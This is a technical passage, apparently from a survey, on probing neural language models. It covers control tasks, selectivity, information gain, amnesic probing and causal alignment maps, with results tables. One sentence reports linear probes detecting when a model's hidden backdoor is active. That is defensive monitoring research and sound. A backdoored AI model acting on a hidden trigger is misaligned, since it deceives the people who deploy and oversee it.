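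Some recent studies take the data-processing result as their starting point. *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate* (2026) examined MDM, a model that generates human movement by removing noise step by step and estimates the finished movement at each step. A linear probe on the last layer predicted the finished movement's balance better than a calculation from that estimate did. The paper explains that such representations cannot be distinguished by their total information, but differ in how much of it a given readout can use. *Before the Choice* (2026) similarly argues that the aim of probing a deterministic model is to find out how it organises information already in the input.

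The result also affects how to read a curve of probe scores across layers. *Understanding Probe Behaviors through Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (2023) notes that a linear probe's estimate of mutual information often peaks in the middle layers. The true value cannot rise from one layer to the next when each layer is computed entirely from the previous one, so any rise in the curve must reflect a change in how much a linear probe can extract.

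### The case against control tasks

Pimentel and colleagues agree that probing needs a baseline but object to random labels assigned by word type. In such a task, *love* is always a noun or always a verb, which removes the ambiguity that makes tagging depend on context. A lookup table with no learned parameters can then reach the ceiling on control accuracy described earlier by returning the label a word had in the training text, or the most common label if the word is new.

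But Hewitt and Liang designed the control task to be solvable only by memorising, and they describe this ceiling themselves. The lookup table also has an advantage because it receives the word itself, whereas a probe receives a vector. If every vector is unique, as Pimentel and colleagues assume, a table of training vectors would never find a match in new text. A probe must first learn to recognise the word from its vector, and the control partly measures how easily it can do so. The criticism does show that the control task is a poor model of a linguistic task, so failing it doesn't show that a probe would struggle with language.

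Their other objection is that selectivity favours probes that are bad at memorising, although memorising is part of knowing a language. German speakers have to learn that a spoon is masculine (*der Löffel*), a fork feminine (*die Gabel*) and a knife neuter (*das Messer*). But this objection concerns what the network may have memorised, whereas selectivity is meant to detect what the probe memorises from its own labels. If the network has learned the gender of each noun and stores it consistently, a probe trained on some nouns can predict the gender of others, but if the probe has to learn each noun separately, its success could come from word identity alone.

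Pimentel and colleagues also reinterpret two of Hewitt and Liang's examples. In one, the MLP often misclassified singular names ending in *-s* as plural, which Hewitt and Liang saw as a sign that it was less faithful to the representation. Pimentel and colleagues reply that the MLP was more accurate overall, so the linear probe must mislead more often. But the MLP was only 0.1 points more accurate, a difference that changing the random seed could produce.

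The other example is the comparison between ELMo's second layer and an untrained network. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on the trained layer, but the MLP was not. Pimentel and colleagues, who mistakenly describe the untrained network as ELMo's input layer, recommend an even more complex probe. By their own argument, this would not help, because if both networks preserve the whole sentence, a perfect probe would score the same on both and the difference seen with the linear probe would disappear.

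*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) describes a similar problem in causal analysis, where researchers test whether a network carries out a particular algorithm by matching the algorithm's steps to the network's internal vectors. The paper proves that if the matching function can be arbitrarily complex, then under mild conditions any algorithm matches any network perfectly. In its experiments, even networks with random weights matched almost perfectly.

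### Control functions and gain

Instead of changing the labels, Pimentel and colleagues change the vectors. A control function *c* takes a word's contextual vector, identifies the word, and returns a vector that is the same wherever that word occurs. In practice, researchers can just look up the word in the corpus. The gain is the information lost by removing the context:

gain = I(Z;R) − I(Z;*c*(R)) = H(Z|*c*(R)) − H(Z|R)

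Because *c*(R) is computed from R, the gain cannot be negative. It equals the mutual information between the tag and the contextual vector once the word is known. To estimate it, researchers train one probe on each kind of vector and subtract the contextual probe's cross-entropy from the other's. The true gain is then

estimated gain + KL(contextual probe) − KL(word-only probe)

so the estimate can be wrong in either direction.

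Pimentel and colleagues estimated the gain for multilingual BERT in 11 languages, probing both parts of speech and dependency labels. They used fastText and one-hot vectors as the word-only vectors. For each estimate, they trained 50 MLPs of different sizes and kept the one with the lowest cross-entropy on validation data. The table shows the uncertainty about part of speech that remained with each kind of vector, then BERT's gain over fastText on both tasks. All values are in bits, with percentages of H(Z) in brackets.

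| Language | Training tokens (tagging) | BERT, remaining | fastText, remaining | Gain, part of speech | Gain, dependency labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 72,869 | 0.36 | 0.29 | −0.06 (−2.0%) | 0.13 (3.1%) |
| Czech | 1,173,281 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.02 (0.5%) | 0.17 (4.1%) |
| English | 203,762 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.16 (4.4%) | 0.55 (12.2%) |
| Finnish | 162,584 | 0.25 | 0.19 | −0.06 (−2.0%) | 0.10 (2.2%) |
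| Indonesian | 97,495 | 0.38 | 0.35 | −0.03 (−0.8%) | 0.36 (8.6%) |
| Korean | 295,899 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.27 (8.8%) | 0.36 (8.7%) |
| Marathi | 2,997 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.14 (4.4%) | 0.26 (6.5%) |
| Tamil | 6,329 | 0.58 | 0.47 | −0.11 (−3.5%) | 0.06 (1.6%) |
| Telugu | 5,082 | 0.42 | 0.42 | −0.00 (−0.1%) | 0.23 (6.2%) |
| Turkish | 37,769 | 0.36 | 0.23 | −0.13 (−4.2%) | 0.05 (1.2%) |
| Urdu | 108,674 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.09 (2.8%) | 0.30 (8.0%) |

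BERT beat fastText on parts of speech in only five of the 11 languages. It beat fastText on dependency labels in all 11, but by at most 12.2% of H(Z). Pimentel and colleagues conclude that BERT encodes little more about syntax than a simple baseline, and that tagging may be a poor task for studying syntax in contextual vectors.

BERT's contribution looks small because the percentages are shares of the total uncertainty, most of which the word alone removes. For English dependency labels, fastText left 1.00 bits of uncertainty and BERT left 0.45, so BERT removed 55% of what fastText left. For English parts of speech, it removed about 41%.

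The negative gains also show how far the probes were from perfect. The true gain in Turkish cannot be below zero, so the BERT probe's error must have exceeded the fastText probe's by at least 0.13 bits. Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge that such results come from the difficulty of fitting probes to limited data. *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate* interprets negative gains in its own measurements the same way.

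The comparison between fastText and one-hot vectors is even clearer evidence of this. If each word has its own fastText vector, both kinds of vectors identify the word and so contain the same information about its tag, and perfect probes would give the same result for both. But in Tamil, fastText left 0.47 bits of uncertainty and one-hot vectors left 1.57, so BERT's gain was −0.11 bits over fastText and 0.99 bits over one-hot vectors. That gap of 1.1 bits comes entirely from the probes and their data. A probe on one-hot vectors can only guess the tag of a word that wasn't in its training data, whereas a probe on fastText vectors can use information about the word's spelling.

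### The concession on ease of extraction

Pimentel and colleagues accept that BERT may make syntax easier to extract even though it adds no information. They write that better representations should make probes easier to learn, and recommend that future work focus on ease of extraction. Description length is one way to measure this. This narrows the objection considerably, because many researchers who prefer simple probes were already interested in ease of extraction.

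In *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, Pimentel and Cotterell (2021) call the earlier conclusion unintuitive and attribute it to a failure to account for limited data. With unlimited data and computation, they write, "there is no point in using pre-trained functions".

Their replacement, Bayesian mutual information, treats the probe as an agent that starts with prior beliefs and updates them using *N* labelled examples, *d*. It is the difference between two cross-entropies:

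I(R→Z | *d*) = H(Z | *d*) − H(Z | R, *d*)

The score is the agent's cross-entropy when it predicts the tag without the vector, minus its cross-entropy when it uses the vector. Pimentel and Cotterell choose priors that make the score zero before the agent has seen any labels. Under suitable conditions, as *N* grows, the score approaches the true mutual information if the agent's family of probes includes the true distribution, and otherwise approaches the information that family can use.

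The data-processing inequality does not hold for this score, so a layer of a network can increase it. Extra information can also hurt. Suppose that two coins are fair and independent, but an agent with no data believes that they match two times out of three. Without seeing the other coin, the agent needs 1 bit to encode the result of a toss. When it does see the other coin, it needs

−½ log₂(2/3) − ½ log₂(1/3) ≈ 1.085 bits

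so its Bayesian mutual information is −0.085 bits, although the true mutual information is zero.

Pimentel and Cotterell plotted the score against the number of labels for part-of-speech tagging and dependency labels. With very few labels, BERT's large vectors made the agents overfit and do worse than they would have with no vectors. With plenty of English data, ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, made the most information available. The score therefore depends on the amount of data, as codelength does. In *Pareto Probing*, published between these two papers, Pimentel and colleagues had already moved from choosing the best-fitting probe to reporting accuracy and complexity together.

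### Do selectivity and gain agree?

Zhu and Rudzicz defend Hewitt and Liang's distinction with the decomposition described earlier, in which a low cross-entropy can come from informative vectors or from a small KL. This is correct. But Pimentel and colleagues could reply that when the vectors are fixed, only the KL can change, and a smaller KL always gives a better estimate.

Zhu and Rudzicz also claim that selectivity and gain are equivalent ways of choosing a probe. If both are measured in cross-entropy, the error of each as an estimate of information has the form

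KL(real probe) − KL(control probe)

apart from a constant. But the control probes have different jobs. For selectivity, the probe predicts random labels from the real vectors. For gain, it predicts real labels from vectors without context. There is no general reason why the two should have the same KL.

The proof makes them match by assuming perfect randomisation, which requires the control labels to be independent of the vectors and the control function's output to be independent of the real labels. Labels assigned by word type violate the first condition, as explained earlier, and vectors assigned by word type violate the second. When Pimentel and colleagues gave each English word a fixed random vector, their probe reduced the uncertainty about its part of speech from 3.61 bits to 0.72.

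To test the claim, Zhu and Rudzicz ranked their probes on multilingual BERT by selectivity, measured in accuracy, and by gain, measured in cross-entropy. The table gives Spearman correlations between the rankings, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated.

| Language | Selectivity and gain | Selectivity: accuracy and cross-entropy | Gain: accuracy and cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
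| French | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| Spanish | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.13 |

They write that the two criteria "highly agree", because the correlations in the first column are similar to those in the other two columns, which they call strong baselines. But all of these correlations are close to zero. If the scores followed a joint normal distribution, a correlation of 0.09 to 0.16 would mean that the two criteria rank a random pair of probes the same way about 53% to 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

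The other columns each compare two versions of the same criterion, one in accuracy and one in cross-entropy, and even these hardly agree. So the low values in the first column may come partly from mixing accuracy with cross-entropy, not only from using different controls. Zhu and Rudzicz found that some general choices, such as a small weight decay, do well under both criteria. That may be useful for designing probes, but it doesn't make the two rankings interchangeable.

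In *Probing via Prompting*, selectivity clearly conflicts with another control, the untrained baseline. The paper's prompting method adds trainable vectors to the start of GPT-2's input so that the model itself outputs the tag, without a separate classifier. The table gives percentages for this method, an MLP probe and a linear probe.

| Method | Accuracy, trained GPT-2 | Control accuracy, trained GPT-2 | Selectivity | Accuracy, untrained GPT-2 | Trained minus untrained |
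|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.3 | 74.5 | 19.8 | 13.1 | 81.1 |
| MLP | 94.0 | 69.6 | 24.4 | 47.9 | 46.1 |
| Linear | 89.6 | 48.8 | 40.8 | 38.8 | 50.7 |

Prompting has the lowest selectivity but by far the largest margin over the untrained model, where it did little better than always guessing the most common tag (12.6%). So it is the best of the three at learning random labels from a trained network, even though it is the worst at learning tags from an untrained one. One likely reason is that the prompt repeats the word just before the answer, and a trained GPT-2 can easily use that to identify the word.

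### The selectivity of a perfect probe

When the vectors identify the word, selectivity in bits is, as derived earlier,

KL꜀ − KL − H(Z|R)

where KL꜀ and KL are the probe's errors on the control task and the real one. A perfect probe makes no error on either task, so its selectivity is

−H(Z|R)

A perfect probe's selectivity is zero if the vectors fully determine the real tags and negative otherwise. This also holds when selectivity is measured by accuracy, because a perfect probe gets 100% on the control task and cannot do better than that on the real one.

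Suppose the vectors identify every word and leave 0.05 bits of uncertainty about each word's real tag.

| Probe | Control error, KL꜀ | Real error, KL | Bits lost from the mutual information bound | Selectivity (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.05 |
| MLP | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Linear | 1.60 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 1.47 |

Selectivity and the tightness of the bound on mutual information rank the probes in opposite orders. The linear probe has the highest selectivity, because it is so bad at learning the random labels, but it gives the loosest bound, while the perfect probe has the lowest selectivity and gives the exact mutual information.

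Positive selectivity can also come from limited data alone. Suppose an ideal learner's training data included 95% of the words in the test text, and there are three equally likely control labels. The learner can only guess the labels of the other words, so its average control loss is 0.05 × log₂ 3, or 0.079 bits per token. If it could still predict the real tags as well as the vectors allow, with a loss of 0.05 bits per token, its selectivity would be 0.079 − 0.05 = 0.029 bits.

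The derivation requires the vectors to identify the word. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, tested how often this holds in practice. They trained a linear map to recover the input vectors from BERT's vectors, then looked for the nearest input vector in the same text. From the last layer, this identified 93% of tokens. The test was easier than choosing from the whole vocabulary, since the texts were only 26 to 92 tokens long. But a more expressive probe may identify tokens that a linear map misses.

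They also used gradients to estimate how strongly each input token influenced a vector. At the last layer, a token's own input accounted for a median of only 10.7% of that influence, so a vector can draw mostly on context and still reveal the word. If some vectors do not identify the word, the control labels also remain partly uncertain, and this uncertainty, H(C|R), must be added to the formula. A perfect probe could then have positive selectivity because the vectors had lost information about words.

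### When to use each kind of probe

The mutual-information argument is a good reason to use the strongest available probe when the question is whether anyone could recover a property from the vectors. Suppose a researcher has tried to remove gender from a network's representations. A linear probe might find nothing while an MLP still predicts gender easily, which would show that gender is still recoverable. Even the strongest probe's score is only a lower bound on the information in the vectors, so a low score does not prove that the information is gone. The strongest probe is also appropriate when the vectors have clearly lost part of the input, for example because someone has compressed a long text into a few numbers.

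The argument does not support using the most accurate probe to find out what a network has learned. A perfect probe would score the same on a trained network and an untrained one, as long as both preserve the input. Researchers can distinguish the two only with limited probes or limited data. Those limits are therefore part of the measurement, and researchers need to choose them deliberately and report them.

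Selectivity shows only how easily a particular probe, with particular data, learns real labels compared with arbitrary ones. Barez and colleagues treat high selectivity as proof that the representation encodes the property, but say that low selectivity leaves the source of the probe's success uncertain.

Hewitt and Liang's MLP was more accurate than the bilinear probe on dependency edges, but its selectivity was slightly negative. This is no reason to dismiss the MLP, since even a perfect probe would have zero or negative selectivity on vectors that identify every word and its position. Hewitt and Liang themselves accept that an MLP may be the better choice when a simpler probe cannot extract the syntax, although they would still adjust its settings to make it more selective.

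## Testing whether the model uses what a probe finds

A probe can be accurate and selective, with a short codelength, even if the rest of the network does not use the property it predicts. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a language model that has one extra neuron, whose value is −1 if the subject of a sentence is masculine and +1 if it is feminine. A linear probe would need only a few labelled sentences to learn to predict gender from this neuron. But the neuron has no outgoing connections, so deleting it would not change the text the model writes.

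A property is extractable if a probe can predict its labels from the model's vectors, but the model uses the property only if removing it from the vectors would change the output. Monitoring a model may require only that the property be extractable. For example, Barez and colleagues describe linear probes that detected, with an AUROC above 0.99, when a model's hidden backdoor was active. Such probes are useful whether or not the model depends on the signal they detect. Explaining the model's behaviour requires evidence that the model uses the property.

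### Properties that the training task does not need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks on a task in which a chosen property was useless, then probed for that property. The task was natural language inference, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. For one dataset, they kept only pairs in which both sentences had a past-tense main verb, so tense could not help the network choose an answer. They made a similar dataset with only singular subjects and another with only singular objects. For comparison, they trained the same kinds of network on equally large samples of the full dataset, where the property varied.

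The probes were MLPs with 200 hidden units. The words that revealed the property differed between the probe's training and test sentences, so memorising words could not explain the results. The table gives probe accuracy in per cent for an LSTM that averages its vectors over the sentence. Each cell shows the result when the property varied in training, then when it was constant. Always guessing one label would score 50%.

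| Property | Pretrained word embeddings | Random initial embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9 / 82.8 | 63.8 / 63.1 |
| Subject number | 79.5 / 78.8 | 68.5 / 69.1 |
| Object number | 76.1 / 75.5 | 63.9 / 63.8 |

Across all four kinds of network tested, making the property useless never lowered probe accuracy by more than 2.6 points. Accuracy was about 10 to 20 points lower when the embeddings started out random, so a considerable part of what the probes found came from the pretrained embeddings.

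When a property is held constant, a network doesn't need it for the task, but training doesn't push the network to discard it either. Ravichander and colleagues therefore added an artificial task in which the irrelevant property did vary. The network had to determine whether two strings of the letters *a* and *b* began with the same letter. In one version, they inserted a *c* at random into half the strings, and probes could still detect it well above chance.

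Detection became less accurate when the researchers made the network's vectors smaller, although accuracy on the main task stayed about the same. If two networks perform equally well, the one with larger vectors may therefore rank higher in a probing study just because it retains more details it doesn't need.

### Removing a property from BERT

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested for use by removing a property from BERT's final vectors and measuring the damage:

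1. Train a linear probe to predict the property.
2. Remove the directions that the probe uses. For one direction *w* of length 1, this means replacing each vector *h* with *h* − (*h*·*w*)*w*.
3. Train a new probe on the changed vectors, and repeat until a probe does at most one point better than always guessing the most common label.
4. Give the changed vectors to BERT's word-prediction layer and measure how often it still predicts the right word.

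Removing directions can reduce a model's accuracy regardless of what they encode, so the researchers also removed the same number of random directions as a comparison. All values in the table are percentages except the number of directions. Before any removal, BERT predicted 94% of the words correctly. This accuracy is high because the input included the word to be predicted.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Directions removed (of 768) | Word prediction after removal | After random removal |
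|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels | 76.0 | 11.4 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Fine-grained part of speech | 89.5 | 13.2 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Coarse part of speech | 92.3 | 31.8 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entities | 93.5 | 86.1 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

The properties rank very differently by probe accuracy than by the damage done by removing them. Named entities have the highest probe accuracy, but removing them lowers word-prediction accuracy by only 10.9 points. Dependency labels have the lowest probe accuracy, and removing them lowers word-prediction accuracy by 87.1 points. Elazar and colleagues report a Spearman correlation of 8.5, evidently meaning 0.085, with a p-value of 0.871. Recalculating it from the table gives 0.086 for the word-prediction accuracy that remains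 and −0.086 for the accuracy lost, so they seem to have used the accuracy that remains. Either way, the correlation is close to zero, but with only six properties it would have to reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level.

The disagreement also depends on the choice of scores. Named entities rank first in accuracy partly because 86% of words have the same label. If we rank the properties by how much the probe's accuracy exceeds that of always guessing the most common label, the correlation with the damage rises to 0.77. The damage exactly follows the number of directions removed. If we subtract the damage caused by removing random directions, fine-grained parts of speech rank first, with 44 points of additional damage, and dependency labels fall to fourth, with 5. The last figure is hard to interpret because removing 738 random directions had already destroyed most of BERT's accuracy.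 Elazar and colleagues avoid claiming that one property matters more than another.

The phrase boundaries are clearer evidence. Probes predict them about 25 points better than the baseline, but removing this information doesn't hurt the model's performance. This result depends on the input, however. When the researchers masked the word to be predicted, as in BERT's training, removing phrase starts and ends lowered performance by 0.8 and 1.5 points, compared with less than 0.5 for random directions.

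Removing a property may also remove others that correlate with it. To check, Elazar and colleagues attached the correct labels to the changed vectors and retrained the prediction layer. Accuracy rose to about 96% or 97% for the bottom four properties in the table and 92.7% for fine-grained parts of speech, but only 73.8% for dependency labels. Retraining did not recover about 20 of the 87 points lost for dependency labels, which suggests that removing them also removed some unrelated information.

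Hewitt and Liang's control task does not work well here. Removing the directions that predict the random labels assigned to words removes information about each word's identity, which BERT needs to predict words. Removing these directions did more damage than removing random directions, but less than removing the linguistic properties.

Layers can also rank differently by probe accuracy than by the damage done when the probed information is removed. With unmasked input, probes predicted coarse parts of speech with over 80% accuracy from every layer, but removing that information did the most damage at layer 11. With masked input, probes predicted the tags accurately only from the last layers, but removal at layer 3 was among the most damaging.

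### Why deleting one direction is not enough

Many researchers use a quicker version of this test that deletes only the direction found by a single probe. They take a large loss of performance as evidence that the model needs the property and a small loss as evidence that it doesn't. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows that neither conclusion follows, because the property usually remains in the vectors.

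Suppose a vector contains the same label twice, *h* = (*y*, *y*), and a probe reads the first copy. Deleting that copy leaves (0, *y*), so the old probe fails, but a new probe can read the second copy perfectly. The network's performance collapses if it also relied on the first copy and doesn't change if it relied on the second. Neither outcome shows whether the network could work without the label, because the vector still contains it.

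Jiang trained small networks on three tasks that involve tracking something through a sequence: whether the number of ones so far is odd (parity), the result of successive rearrangements of three items, and how deeply brackets are nested. After deleting one direction, Jiang trained a new probe on the changed vectors. In 58 of 60 runs, the new probe's accuracy was within 2 points of the original probe's. Barez and colleagues describe the repeated procedure in their survey, but their formula for amnesic probing removes only one direction, so a reader who applied it once would be running the test that Jiang criticises.

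Jiang then removed directions repeatedly, up to 100 of the 128. The table gives averages over four runs for a transformer and for Mamba, a network that updates a running state instead of using attention. Losses are percentages of the network's original accuracy above chance.

| Task and network | Directions removed | New probe's accuracy (%) | Chance (%) | Loss | Loss from random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
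| Parity, transformer | 96 | 65.6 | 50.0 | 94.5 | 0.1 |
| Parity, Mamba | 72 | 51.2 | 50.0 | 46.4 | 0.0 |
| Rearrangements, transformer | 96 | 19.4 | 16.7 | 96.8 | 3.9 |
| Rearrangements, Mamba | 97 | 22.2 | 16.7 | 97.4 | 1.0 |
| Brackets, transformer | 100 | 31.4 | 9.1 | 93.2 | 58.6 |
| Brackets, Mamba | 100 | 44.6 | 9.1 | 69.9 | 30.7 |

On parity and rearrangements, deleting a single direction lowered performance by at most 4.9%, which would have suggested that the networks barely used these properties. Repeated removal lowered it by 78% to 98% in nine of the ten combinations of task and network, all except Mamba on parity. An appendix gives single-direction losses of 19% and 32% on parity, so the contrast may be smaller than the main text suggests. On brackets, removing 100 directions was destructive even when they were chosen at random, so removing fewer gives a fairer comparison. Removing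 32 directions lowered the transformer's performance by 83%, compared with 4% for 32 random directions.

Training a new probe can also cast doubt on what the larger losses show. An LSTM lost 96.5% of its performance on parity after Jiang removed 100 directions, but a new probe still predicted parity with 85.9% accuracy. By Jiang's argument, much of that loss may have come from disturbing the form in which the network normally receives the information.

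One Mamba run had the opposite problem. After Jiang removed 23 directions from the last layer, a linear probe predicted parity with only 51.4% accuracy, but the network performed as well as before. Everything in the output has to pass through the last layer, so the vectors must still have contained parity in a form that the probe couldn't detect.

Jiang also compared linear probes with MLPs on the original vectors. At the layers used for the main conclusions, the MLP was at most 0.75 points more accurate, so a linear probe missed little. At Mamba's first layer on the bracket task, it was 6 points more accurate. These comparisons do not show what an MLP could recover after the removal, and Jiang describes removing nonlinear information as an open problem.

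In larger pretrained networks, probe accuracy and the damage from deleting a single direction peaked at different layers on the bracket task. For Mamba-130M, the probe was most accurate at layer 23 (99.0%), where deleting its direction caused a 0.7% loss. The largest loss, 46%, came at layer 19. For the reason Jiang gives, this shows only that the model is more sensitive to losing the probe's direction at layer 19, not that it needs the property more there.

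### Matching a network to an algorithm

A more ambitious causal test checks whether a network carries out a specific algorithm. In "Juana and Kristi found a mango. Kristi gave it to", the next word should be *Juana*. A simple algorithm for such sentences first works out whether the giver is the first or the second person named, then answers with the other name. The position of the giver is an intermediate variable, and researchers can test whether some part of the network's vector plays the same role:

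1. Run the network on the sentence above, where the giver was named second, and on another in which the giver was named first.
2. Copy the part of the vector thought to represent the giver's position from the second run into the first.
3. Check whether the network now answers *Kristi*, as the algorithm would if someone changed its variable in the same way.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps that give the algorithm's answer. The relevant part of the vector may not be a set of individual neurons, so researchers train an invertible function, called the alignment map, to rearrange the vector before the swap and restore it afterwards. The map has the same role as the probe in a probing study, and an expressive map can create a match by itself.

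*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* proves this for maps of unlimited complexity. It assumes that every input has its own vector at each layer, so a map can in principle be used to identify the input and compute the algorithm's variables from it. It also assumes that some vector produces each possible output, so after the swap the inverse map can supply a vector that makes the network give the right answer. The proof shows that such a map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from limited data.

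The experiments show that learning a nonlinear map between an algorithm and a model can be feasible. The researchers tested language models of four sizes, from 31 to 410 million parameters, on sentences like the one above. Only the two largest learned the task, but nonlinear maps matched the algorithm to all four. The match was perfect for untrained models of every size and less accurate for the two smallest models after training. Ranking models by the accuracy of the match would therefore place the two smallest higher before training than after it.

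The choice of map also changed the ranking of layers. On a task about whether pairs of inputs are equal, linear maps matched the algorithm much worse at a small network's third layer than at its first. With nonlinear maps, accuracy was close to perfect at every layer.

### Controls and restrictions for the map

An untrained network is a natural control for an alignment map. Because the map is invertible, applying it without swapping anything leaves the network's output unchanged, so an untrained network still fails the task. If swaps still produce the right answers, the map must be supplying what the network lacks.

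Subtracting the score on the untrained network from the score on the trained one gives a counterpart to selectivity. For the largest language model, an eight-layer nonlinear map scored almost perfectly both before and throughout training, so the difference is close to zero. A linear map came close to a perfect score only on the fully trained model, so its difference is much larger. The linear map therefore ranks higher on this measure even though the nonlinear map is more accurate, much like the reversal between linear probes and MLPs in part-of-speech tagging.

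A second control uses different names in the training and test sentences. The learned map had low accuracy on the new names, so its earlier success had depended on names it had seen. The paper notes that earlier researchers had adapted Hewitt and Liang's control task to this kind of analysis.

Another option is to report how complex the map has to be. As training of the largest model progressed, simpler and simpler maps were enough for a perfect match. This resembles a shorter codelength, because the algorithm became easier to find in the vectors. But the paper offers no principled way to weigh a map's complexity against its accuracy, and notes that probing research never settled this question either.

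Researchers have defended several restrictions on the map, each based on an assumption about how networks store information:

- Using no map at all, and swapping individual neurons, assumes that neurons are the natural units.
- A rotation assumes that each variable occupies its own set of directions, which need not line up with neurons.
- Any invertible linear map, the choice made in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025), can also stretch the vectors and change the angles between directions.

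*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) offers some support for linear maps. It reports that nobody had yet found a pretrained large language model that stored a causal variable nonlinearly, though it cites small recurrent networks that clearly do. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* recommends a linear map when there is reason to believe that the variable is encoded linearly.

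Even a linear map can create a false match by joining two unrelated directions. In a simplified version of the extra-neuron example, each vector has two numbers. The first is −3 for a masculine subject and 3 for a feminine one, and the network ignores it. The network outputs *is* when the second is negative and *are* when it is positive. "The man next to the counter" has the vector (−3, −1), and "The woman next to the counter" has (3, −1).

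Suppose the map picks out the diagonal direction (1, 1). Copying the woman's value along this direction into the man's vector adds 3 to both numbers and gives (0, 2), so the verb changes from *is* to *are*. This wrongly suggests that the network uses gender to decide whether a verb is plural. Deleting the first number would show that it doesn't, because the output would stay the same.

Sutter and colleagues call such false matches parasite features. They found these features in pretrained models on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition tasks, using linear maps only slightly more expressive than rotations. A rule that makes verbs plural after feminine subjects could serve as a control task, since no competent model of English should follow it. If a map matches that rule about as well as it matches the algorithm under study, a high score is weak evidence that the network implements the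 algorithm.
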